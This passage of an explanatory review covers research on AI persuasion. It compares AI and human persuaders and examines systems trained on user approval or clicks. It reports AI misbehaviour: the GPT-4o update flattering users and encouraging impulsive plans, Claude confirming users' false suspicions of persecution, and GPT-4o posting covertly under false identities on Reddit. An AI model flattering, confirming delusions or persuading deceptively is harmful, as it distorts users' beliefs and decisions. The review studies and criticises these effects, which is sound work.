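In the first three of the four studies, each target rated one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. The target then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Targets did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. Some targets took part several times, with a different proposal each time within a study, but persuaders normally talked to a different target in each round. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

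Six AI models acted as persuaders over the course of the research, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them to argue with facts and evidence, the strategy that had changed opinions most in the *Science* study. The models moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points on average. The table shows the human persuaders' results.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
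|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The selected laypeople came from a three-week knockout tournament. It began with 1,154 online workers, who held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 targets. The most persuasive advanced after each of the four rounds, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. This group was 2.5 points more persuasive than the random laypeople, but selection may not be the only reason, because its members also had practice, advance notice, twice the hourly pay and larger bonuses.

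All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. For each conversation, the debaters and the selected laypeople earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effect as a share of the AI's, so a debater who moved opinions 60% as far as the AI would earn £9. The four best persuaders in every group except the random laypeople also won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

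The average could hide a few people who were as good as the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two studies. They pulled each estimate towards the group's average to allow for the small number of conversations. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's effect in those studies. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been as good as the AI.

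The AI's lead was widest among people who began by disagreeing with the proposal. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial ratings and 3.7 points for someone three quarters of the way up. Part of this pattern arises because people who already agree have less room to move on the scale.

### Coaching the debaters

None of the human persuaders had much feedback before these contests. The debaters' practice conversations gave them no information about how persuasive they had been, and the laypeople in the tournament learned only whether they had advanced. In the second study, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them:

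- read their own transcripts from the first study, about 20 each, marked with how far each conversation had moved the target
- pick any point in a transcript and see what the AI would have written there
- chat with the AI and read its instructions

They then argued about the same policies again, for the same rewards. Their messages were 19% longer than before, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The researchers had reason to hope for a larger gain, because people have become better at board games by studying programs that beat them.

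The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points in the first study to 4.1 in the second. Only about half of this drop came from the debaters' improvement. The rest apparently came from a slightly lower estimate of the AI's effect in the second study. (The table gives 4.6 points because it compares the debaters with the AI's average over three studies.)

It's unclear how much of the one-point gain came from the coaching, because there was no comparison group of returning debaters who weren't coached. The gain also includes the benefit of more practice and of knowing the policies better. But the result doesn't show that the coaching was useless. The data are consistent with a true gain of 2.5 points, which would have closed about two fifths of the original gap.

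One reason for the small gain may be that the debaters could learn very little from their scores. People's opinions shift for many reasons besides the persuader's choice of words. The width of the confidence interval implies that the result of a single conversation varies by roughly 17 points around the average. Suppose a debater had told a personal story in ten of her 20 conversations and quoted statistics in the other ten. Even if both methods worked equally well, chance could put one of them 15 points ahead. Like an adviser who learns from yes-or-no choices, she would need hundreds of conversations to detect a difference of a few points.

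The AI-written replies showed debaters what to imitate, so they didn't have to work out from their own scores what had succeeded. The debaters began writing longer messages with more facts, which looks more like imitation than learning from scores. However, every returning debater had the whole tool, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the examples.

### Speed and length

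Coaching also could not make the debaters write as fast as the AI. In the first study, they took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this advantage in throughput, the rate at which text is produced, explained most of the gap.

To test this, they added a version of the AI to the second study that had to write like a debater. The software held back each reply for about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day with this formula:

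new target = (desired average − share of sample collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

For example, if the models had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the conversations, the target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words.

Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval about ±1.7). The AI scored 4.2 points lower than its normal version, a loss of nearly its entire lead. The models were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that their advantage depended on how much they could write and how fast.

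The researchers think the extra text made the AI more persuasive because it contained more facts. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Targets rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it, but only six or seven points lower on how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit).

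This account can explain why coaching achieved so little. Coached debaters made 54% more claims, going from about 3.0 per conversation to 4.6. The researchers' analysis uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of the number of claims has the same value. Going from the debaters' 3 claims to the AI's 37 takes about 3.6 doublings, and the gap was 6.0 points, so each doubling would be worth about 1.7 points. The coached debaters managed about 0.6 of a doubling, which predicts a gain of 1.0 point, the same as the researchers observed. On this reading, the debaters learned from the AI to make more claims but couldn't type fast enough to add many.

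The same arithmetic fits the slowed AI less well. It should have lost about 2.7 points by going from 37 claims to 12, but it lost 4.2. The coached debaters also matched it with well under half as many claims. In an analysis that included the slowed AI, human persuaders did 1.4 points better than AI ones that made the same number of claims, though this could be chance. Facts may be more persuasive when they come from a person, or shorter messages may leave out explanations that don't count as claims. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

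An argument with more factual claims isn't necessarily more accurate. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A debater who learned from the AI to include more factual claims could therefore learn a good habit or a bad one, depending on which model she studied.

The platform also slowed people down. To keep AI-written text out of the conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone. The human persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that campaign staff who send text messages can paste in prepared answers. If throughput is the main obstacle, a good library of prepared paragraphs might help a human adviser more than another eight hours of coaching.

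Human experts roughly matched a language model in the Oxford-style debates described in *This House Debates AI* (2026), where five raters judged each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but only equal to them on how convincing it was and how well it used evidence. The raters compared two sides, whereas the targets in the policy conversations heard only one. With nobody else there to dispute the AI's 37 claims, making so many may be more effective.

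### Donations, and what remained months later

In the petition experiments, the fact-heavy style that changed opinions was relatively poor at getting people to sign. A fundraiser who was less persuasive than the AI on policy might therefore still raise more money. Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth study tested this with 18 canvassers from the British firm AppcoUK. The firm's team had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023 for Save the Children, the charity used in the study.

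After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each target could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, a kind of information that had worked well in the petition experiments. Targets who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus (about 15 pence) than those who talked to a canvasser, even though this was the task the canvassers knew best. The first version of the paper reported a difference of 10.8 points.

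Targets also rated the AI higher on all seven fundraising methods the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and helping people plan their donation. The researchers had told the model to use only one of them. People who have just decided to give may rate their partner higher on everything, so these ratings are weak evidence about which method raised the money.

The effects did not last. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up survey, about ten months after the conversations in the first two studies and about five months after those in the third.

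| Persuader | Change in opinion at first | At the follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 15% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

The AI's lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.5. When people from the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The researchers had preregistered the main studies but not this follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. But the decay fits the *Science* study, in which GPT-4o's effect had fallen by more than half after one month. Like the reward model in that study, the debaters learned from ratings that people gave immediately after each conversation, so they couldn't learn which changes would last.

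One short conversation is also a poor model of how most advisers work. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. They note that the AI beat strangers, and that this advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. Voice and body language might also help human persuaders, although earlier experiments found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

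### What people learn from acceptance and rejection

The canvassers are an informal test of what years of feedback can teach. The typical canvasser in the policy study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, each with a clear result, since the person either agreed or didn't. Yet the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, about the same as laypeople with 13 practice conversations. Much of what they had learned was presumably of little use here, because it came from asking people for money in person, not from typing about pensions. It's also impossible to separate the effect of feedback from that of experience, because the canvassers had both. To do that, a fundraising firm would have to give some of its staff regular scores and compare them with colleagues who don't get scores.

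Laboratory experiments show more closely how people adjust their advice from round to round. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), two advisers competed for one client, who was looking for a coin hidden in a black or a white urn. In each round, the client first chose which adviser to follow. The advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and stated a confidence from 1 to 5. Everyone then saw what was inside the urn that the chosen adviser had named, and the client chose again.

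An honest adviser would match confidence to the evidence. The participants instead overstated it in general, and overstated it more when the client was following their rival. They exaggerated most when the client ignored them even though they had recently given better advice than the rival. To measure this, the researchers scored each piece of advice as its confidence, counted as positive if the advice was right and negative if it was wrong. They assumed that an adviser keeps a running comparison with the rival:

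new standing = old standing + γ × (own score − rival's score − old standing)

γ sets how quickly the adviser forgets earlier rounds. If γ is 0.2 and an adviser's standing is zero, being right with a confidence of 4 while the rival is right with a confidence of 2 would raise that standing to 0.4. This rule resembles the running average a bandit learner keeps for each message, except that the latest round always gets the same weight.

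In the first three groups (58 people online, 29 in a laboratory and 32 in a brain scanner), a computer played the client and the rival. In the fourth, 16 trios played all the roles, and the pattern was the same. Only the online participants earned more when the client chose them, so the other participants showed it even without a financial reward for being followed. *Blend in or stand out* (2022) later used a version of the game with a raffle and replicated the results.

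Individual advisers varied widely around this average. About a third did the opposite and became less confident when the client ignored them. Hertz and colleagues found that this was more common among people who feared being judged badly, although the link was weak, explaining about 6% of the variation. Feedback may therefore make some advisers push harder and others hold back.

The advisers in this game knew only what the grid had shown them, so sounding more confident gave the client no extra information. They changed how sure they sounded in response to rejection, which makes an adviser's confidence a poorer guide to the truth when the client has stopped listening.

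Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do we advise as one likes?*, studied a second response to feedback, which is to tell people what they already think. In four studies with 346 participants, people advised a partner on whether the true price of a property was higher or lower than the price shown, and how much to bet on it. The partner did not exist, and a program generated his opinions. In the first study, 73 participants judged 66 properties and then judged them again, usually after seeing the partner's opinion, and their advice moved towards it. This happened even in another study that paid participants for accuracy.

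The third and fourth studies added feedback by telling participants, after each piece of advice, whether their partner had accepted it. Some partners preferred advice that agreed with them, and others preferred advice that didn't. A reinforcement learning model best described how participants adapted, which suggests that they learned from acceptance and rejection much as a trained program would. They kept adapting even when their partner rarely accepted their advice.

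People can therefore learn quickly from feedback on their advice, at least when there is little to learn. Luo's participants had to find out whether a partner liked agreement, and every round gave them evidence about this. The debaters had to discover which of countless possible sentences would change a person's mind about the monarchy, and each had 20 noisy scores to learn from.

These experiments also suggest that more feedback could teach human advisers to tell people what they already think. An adviser gets the reward when a partner accepts advice he already agreed with, even though it has not influenced him. Luo and colleagues warn that this habit can harm decisions and help misinformation spread, and the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned a similar one. If a test rewards both sides for acceptance, the human and the machine could therefore become equally agreeable,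 and the test would show little about which is more persuasive.

### A trained human and a fixed machine

The coaching study gave feedback only to the human debaters. The researchers wrote the AI's instructions in advance and didn't update any model between rounds based on how its targets had responded. The study shows that the feedback didn't let the debaters catch up with a ready-made model, but it can't show whether the debaters or the model would gain more from another thousand conversations.

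However, the AI had benefited from feedback indirectly, because researchers had chosen its instructions after comparing strategies across tens of thousands of conversations. No debater could have gathered that much evidence alone. Debaters who saw the AI's instructions through the coaching tool got the same lesson in a sentence, but they could apply it only as fast as they could type.

Training the AI on how people respond to it might widen its lead, but the reward model in the *Science* study added little to the persuasiveness of proprietary models like those the debaters faced. Nobody seems to have tested a model trained this way against coached human experts.

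If human advisers and a language model got equal feedback, the result would depend on whether the advisers were allowed to pool what they learned. A model would learn hardly more from twenty conversations than a debater did. But the debaters together held 1,030 conversations in the first study. If they had used one tactic in half of those and another in the rest, their combined scores could have shown a difference of about three points. A model that serves many people pools its results automatically, since every copy receives the same update. Human advisers would have to share their records and agree on how to interpret them. The debaters had a group chat during the coaching, but each received marked transcripts of only their own conversations.

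No published experiment appears to have given human and AI advisers the same feedback over the same number of rounds. In the referee study by Koster and colleagues, the AI system had far more practice than the people did. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses data from a 20-round sales game in which only the seller knows the quality of each product. The buyer can learn over time whether the seller is honest. But a language model always sells to a person, so the data include no human adviser for comparison.

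*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, because both people and language models advised the same target over five rounds. The targets first answered 30 questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. The researchers set in advance how often the adviser would argue for the right answer. In the experiment that compared the two kinds of adviser, targets learned the correct answer after each conversation. They trusted the language model's advice 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

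This design gives systematic feedback to the person being advised, not the adviser, so it tests how trust develops but not how advisers improve. A record of good advice raised trust in the language models more than it raised trust in human advisers. An AI adviser could therefore increase its advantage over repeated rounds with the same person without learning anything. That depends on its advice being right, since Claude lost influence in the quiz experiment over people who had resisted one of its false arguments.

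Targets also need to find out who was right. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, people followed an always-wrong model 48% of the time and an always-right model 38% of the time. When people did learn the answers, they followed the always-wrong model 21% of the time and the always-right model 67% of the time. The researchers also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. If flattery caused that success, rewarding human or AI advisers for changing people's answers could encourage them to flatter.

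The transcripts that the debaters learned from, each marked with how much it persuaded the target, are also what a developer needs to train a persuasive model. For this reason, and because the conversations often contain personal data, the UK AI Security Institute has a policy against sharing them. Hackenburg and colleagues have released 24 example transcripts, along with the measurements they took from the rest.

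## Deployed systems that learn from users' reactions

Researchers have to recruit and pay people to find out which messages work, while a company with a popular service can see whether its users click, return or leave, and how they rate replies. A few operators have published the results of training a live system on such reactions.

### Advertisements scored by clicks

Meta, which owns Facebook, has trained a system much like the gym's adviser. Its Text Generation tool suggests other ways to word an advertiser's ad. The advertiser can ignore the suggestions, edit them or run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. At first the tool used a small Llama 2 model that Meta had trained to imitate rewritten ads.

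In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe training this model further on clicks. They began with records of advertisers who had tried several texts with the same image and audience. In each pair of texts, they labelled the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as better, then trained a reward model on these pairs. They also tried training the reward model to predict the click-through rate directly, but that version was worse at ranking similar texts.

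They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write texts with a higher score:

score = reward model's rating − β × distance from the original model − α × length

The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing. The third discourages overlong ads, which the model tended to write. β and α set how much each penalty counts. Jiang and colleagues call the trained model AdLlama.

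A ten-week trial in early 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to use either AdLlama or the imitation model it had started from. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks per 1,000 views. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

A copywriter could hardly learn to write better ads from differences this small. By the sample-size formula that Hickey and colleagues give, reliably distinguishing a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% would take about 120,000 views of each text, which Facebook can supply.

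Few studies compare a model before and after training on people's responses, and this one measured real behaviour. But it tested the whole tool, including how advertisers used it. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 text variations each, compared with 16.8 for the others, although they did not create more ads. More variations give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise clicks even if the average text was no more appealing. Some of the 6.7% increase may have come from these extra variations.

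AdLlama has to satisfy both the advertiser who selects a text and the Facebook user who sees it, but only the user's clicks counted in training. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for the real goal, purchases, which are too rare to provide a clear signal. Their main results cover clicks, views, ads and variations, so they can't show whether the ads became less accurate, as El and Zou's simulated sales pitches sometimes did, or whether people were glad they had clicked.

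AdLlama was also trained in a single round on past ads and did not learn from the results of its own texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding those results back into training so the system could explore kinds of text no advertiser had tried. This would bring it much closer to the repeated training Leib and colleagues proposed.

### Chatbots scored by approval

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, used feedback to make people talk for longer. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine and colleagues (2023) describe training a reward model on signs of engagement in users' conversations. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message and sent the one that scored highest. With GPT-J, the model from the die-rolling experiment, this increased the average length of conversations by up to 70% and the share of users who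 came back by more than 30%. Neither figure shows whether users benefited, since people may keep talking because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop.

The best-known case involves GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

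OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. An update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

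A small change in how training weights its signals can make it start to favour flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

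It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company did not report a comparison between versions trained with and without the new signal. It had written in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it already used these ratings to teach its models, so the update may have changed how it used them rather than whether it used them.

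Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comparisons between replies and patterns of use. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably pass. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

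OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o's flattery after about two days of general use. The flattery was conspicuous, and anyone could test for it by describing a bad idea. A chatbot that encouraged only a few vulnerable users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings, would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would penalise flattery that people tire of, but not necessarily advice that changes what satisfies them, as with Alice and her diet.

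### Harm that users approve of

Ratings would be a better guide if people disliked conversations that harmed them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) investigated whether they do, using 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers consider a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

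About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Claude confirmed users' own false suspicions, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, more often than it invented false ideas, which it seldom did. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

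In some conversations, the users' own words suggested that harm had occurred. Some ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of a belief Claude had confirmed. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once.

Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations in a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. The table combines both sets of results.

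| Type of harm | Conversations with signs of actual harm | Thumbs-up rate where there was potential for harm | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments not one's own | None detected | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against one's values | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

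The ratings in the last column matter most for training. People who regretted sending a message gave low ratings, so training on the ratings would discourage the advice that led them to send it, along with other harm that users recognise during the conversation. People who had come to believe something false mostly went on believing it and gave high ratings, so training could also reward harm that users never notice.

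These results do not prove that users preferred the harmful replies. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who want their suspicions confirmed may also give higher ratings in general.

The percentages are also rough. If the larger model wrongly reported harm in one of every 4,000 harmless conversations, those errors would make up about half of the 0.048%. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except the severe ones. But the model can detect regret only if the user expresses it in the same conversation, so Sharma and colleagues think they probably underestimated the harm. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.048% would be 48,000 conversations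 a day.

The researchers also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from made it neither much more nor much less likely to pick a disempowering one. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may explain why it did not show the bias found in users' raw ratings.

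Disempowering potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before that rise, but the overall increase was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues could not attribute it to those models. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about as the models improved, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

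An experiment can separate the effect of a reply from the kind of person who asks for it, which isn't possible with records like these. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 people either sycophantic or more balanced replies about conflicts with other people. Some participants discussed a real conflict of their own. Sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but participants rated these replies more highly, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

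The experiment measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many people later refused to apologise. But it supports OpenAI's explanation for its update. A company that trains a chatbot on ratings or return visits would reward replies that make some users' conflicts worse.

### Messages scored by what patients do

Health researchers have used the same kind of training to help people do things they already intend to do, such as exercise or take medication. Their systems choose from human-written messages, and sensors record what the patient does next. Each patient receives messages over weeks or months, so these trials come closest to repeated advice with feedback from real behaviour.

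*Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues, 2017) reports an early trial with 27 inactive people who had type 2 diabetes. Each had an exercise plan and a phone that recorded how much they walked. An algorithm learned from these records which messages were followed by more activity, and its predictions improved as the trial went on. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes the REINFORCE trial, which used a similar approach with 60 people whose diabetes was poorly controlled. They received electronic pill bottles that recorded when they were opened.

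*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with 13,463 people who wore Fitbit activity trackers. The system chose from a bank of 155 messages.

| Trial | Comparison groups | Result with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yom-Tov and colleagues | Messages chosen by a fixed rule, or weekly reminders | More and faster walking, and a larger fall in blood sugar |
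| REINFORCE | No messages | Medication adherence 13.6 pp higher |
| PEARL, after one month | No messages | 296 more steps a day |
| PEARL, after one month | Messages chosen at random | 218 more steps a day |
| PEARL, after one month | Messages chosen by a fixed rule | 238 more steps a day |

The first two trials are weak evidence that learning from patients' responses made the messages more effective. One had only 27 people, so a few unusually active patients could change the result. In REINFORCE, the plausible range for the gain in adherence is wide, from 1.7 to 27.1 points. Its comparison group also received no messages, so any sensible reminder might have produced the gain, even if no algorithm had learned which one to send.

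PEARL provides a better test because one group received messages picked at random from the same bank. The difference of 218 steps therefore measures the effect of the algorithm's choices, and it equals about 4% of what participants walked before the trial. Random messages seem to have added only about 78 steps compared with none, so most of the benefit came from the choice of message.

This advantage may not have lasted. The only significant lead the researchers report after two months is over people who had received no messages (210 steps). People may have become used to the messages, or the difference may have been too small to detect. The main analysis included only 7,711 of the participants. If people who disliked the messages were more likely to drop out, the results would look better than they should.

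These systems have a safer reward than a chatbot trained on approval, because the person receiving the messages wants the measured behavior to increase. The measure is still a substitute for the real aim, since a patient can open a pill bottle without taking a pill, and extra steps don't help someone with an injured knee. But a system that picks from pre-approved messages can't come up with a more effective false claim, as a language model could.

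### Does laboratory persuasion appear in the world?

These deployments produced much smaller changes than some laboratory experiments, including Hackenburg and colleagues' contests between AI and human experts. Three writers have since argued that such experiments provide little evidence about influence outside the laboratory.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion has had any effect in the real world. He expects to see effects because every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that beat human experts at persuasion in experiments. The explanation he gives in the subtitle on his website is that an AI can't make people listen, even if it can win a debate.

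Simon also considers attention the main obstacle, and adds that people who already hold a view are harder to move. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign. It isn't larger, even though a chatbot writes almost for free, because the campaign must still pay to find people and get them to engage, however persuasive the chatbot is.

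In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's persuasive ability is somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, including holding attention, building relationships and even inventing new ideologies, so a model could beat a professional in a ten-minute chat and still rank below one overall. Linch notes that the fundraising experiment involved donations of less than a pound, and trusts a general impression of AI's effects in the world more than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

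Large effects might also go unnoticed because they fade within months, as most of the opinion change did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. A campaign that changed many minds in spring might have little effect on an autumn election. But effects don't always fade this quickly. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), cited by Linch, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

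The clearest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o there, without the participants' consent. According to Linch, the comments ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. In an OpenAI test where contractors rated written arguments, the same model had ranked only around the 78th percentile.

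On a normal curve, those ranks are about 2.1 and 0.8 standard deviations above average. The two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o is more persuasive outside the laboratory, but the results showed no sign of the expected decline. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic than most experiments, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too.

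People post on the forum because they want others to argue with them, so the model did not have to win their attention, which is the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli describe. The result may therefore apply to someone who asks a chatbot for advice, but not to a voter who ignores campaign messages.

Meta's advertising test also bears on this dispute. Ads written with AdLlama's help had to compete for attention with everything else on Facebook, and training the model on clicks still changed what people did. About 97% of views ended without a click whichever model had helped with the text, as Simon's argument would predict. The change was small, and detecting it required a comparison group of thousands of advertisers. Tadepalli's flat "no" on whether persuasion transfers is therefore too strong if it covers small effects like this one, but it is more plausible for dramatic effects, such as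 chatbots deciding an election.

### When operators hold the data

The absence of evidence counts for more when outsiders would have been likely to find some. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a platform is using a trained system to influence its users. If outsiders would have a 90% chance of noticing such a system, and would never report one that didn't exist, then the absence of reports should lower the probability to about 9%. If they would have a 10% chance of noticing it, the probability should fall only to about 47%.

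Outsiders would have had little chance of detecting the effects of most of the systems described here. To find an effect like AdLlama's, they would need to know which advertisers had used which model, how many people saw each ad and how many clicked. Meta had all of this and could assign the models at random. Someone who collected the same ads from Facebook would see only slight differences in wording. Measuring harm in private conversations is harder still, because outsiders can't read them.

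The published cases are also unrepresentative. Companies have a reason to announce that training raised clicks or kept users talking, and less reason to report that it achieved nothing. If many failed attempts remain unpublished, the published results make such training look more effective than it is. Companies have even less reason to reveal that successful training harmed people. OpenAI explained its sycophantic update after users had already seen the behaviour. Anthropic published evidence of harm that nobody outside the company could have collected, but other companies may have similar records without publishing them.

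Tadepalli's argument therefore works best for persuasion that would leave public traces, such as a sudden shift in votes or a mass movement that began with a chatbot. It applies much less to an assistant that confirms a user's delusion in one of every two thousand conversations. Friends might notice that the user had changed, but they would not know what the assistant had written or how many other people had received similar replies.

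## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Developers can reduce the risk of manipulation by changing what training rewards or by testing the AI adviser before release. Companies can also use labels to warn users, and governments can ban some kinds of manipulation. Researchers have tested the changes to training mainly in simulations, while most experiments on real people have studied labels.

### Rewarding something other than compliance

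Developers could wait to score advice until the person has seen how it turned out. That would penalise lies such as a false booking confirmation, but waiting for a second rating is slow, and many people would never send it. It would be faster to simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before he scores the reply. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Liang and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as a remedy for sycophancy. Later scores wouldn't help in a case like Alice's, though, where the assistant has changed the person's standards.

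Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to remove the reward for changing people's standards. Their recommender earns the sum of three scores for each item a user picks:

1. how much the item appeals to the tastes he has now
2. how much it would have appealed to the tastes he had at the start
3. how much it would have appealed to the tastes he would have developed if the recommender had shown him items at random

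The third score accounts for changes in taste that would happen without any steering. In the example of Bob, three conspiracy theories score −100, 100 and 100 by his changing tastes, for a total of 100. They score a total of −300 by his original tastes. If random content would not have converted him, the third score is also −300. The three scores add up to −500, so converting Bob is no longer worthwhile.

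Nobody can observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from records of users' choices and to predict how a new recommender would change them. They tested the method on simulated users. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the recommender could do better by shifting everyone towards those tastes. The three scores in the table are based on the simulated users' true tastes rather than the network's estimates.

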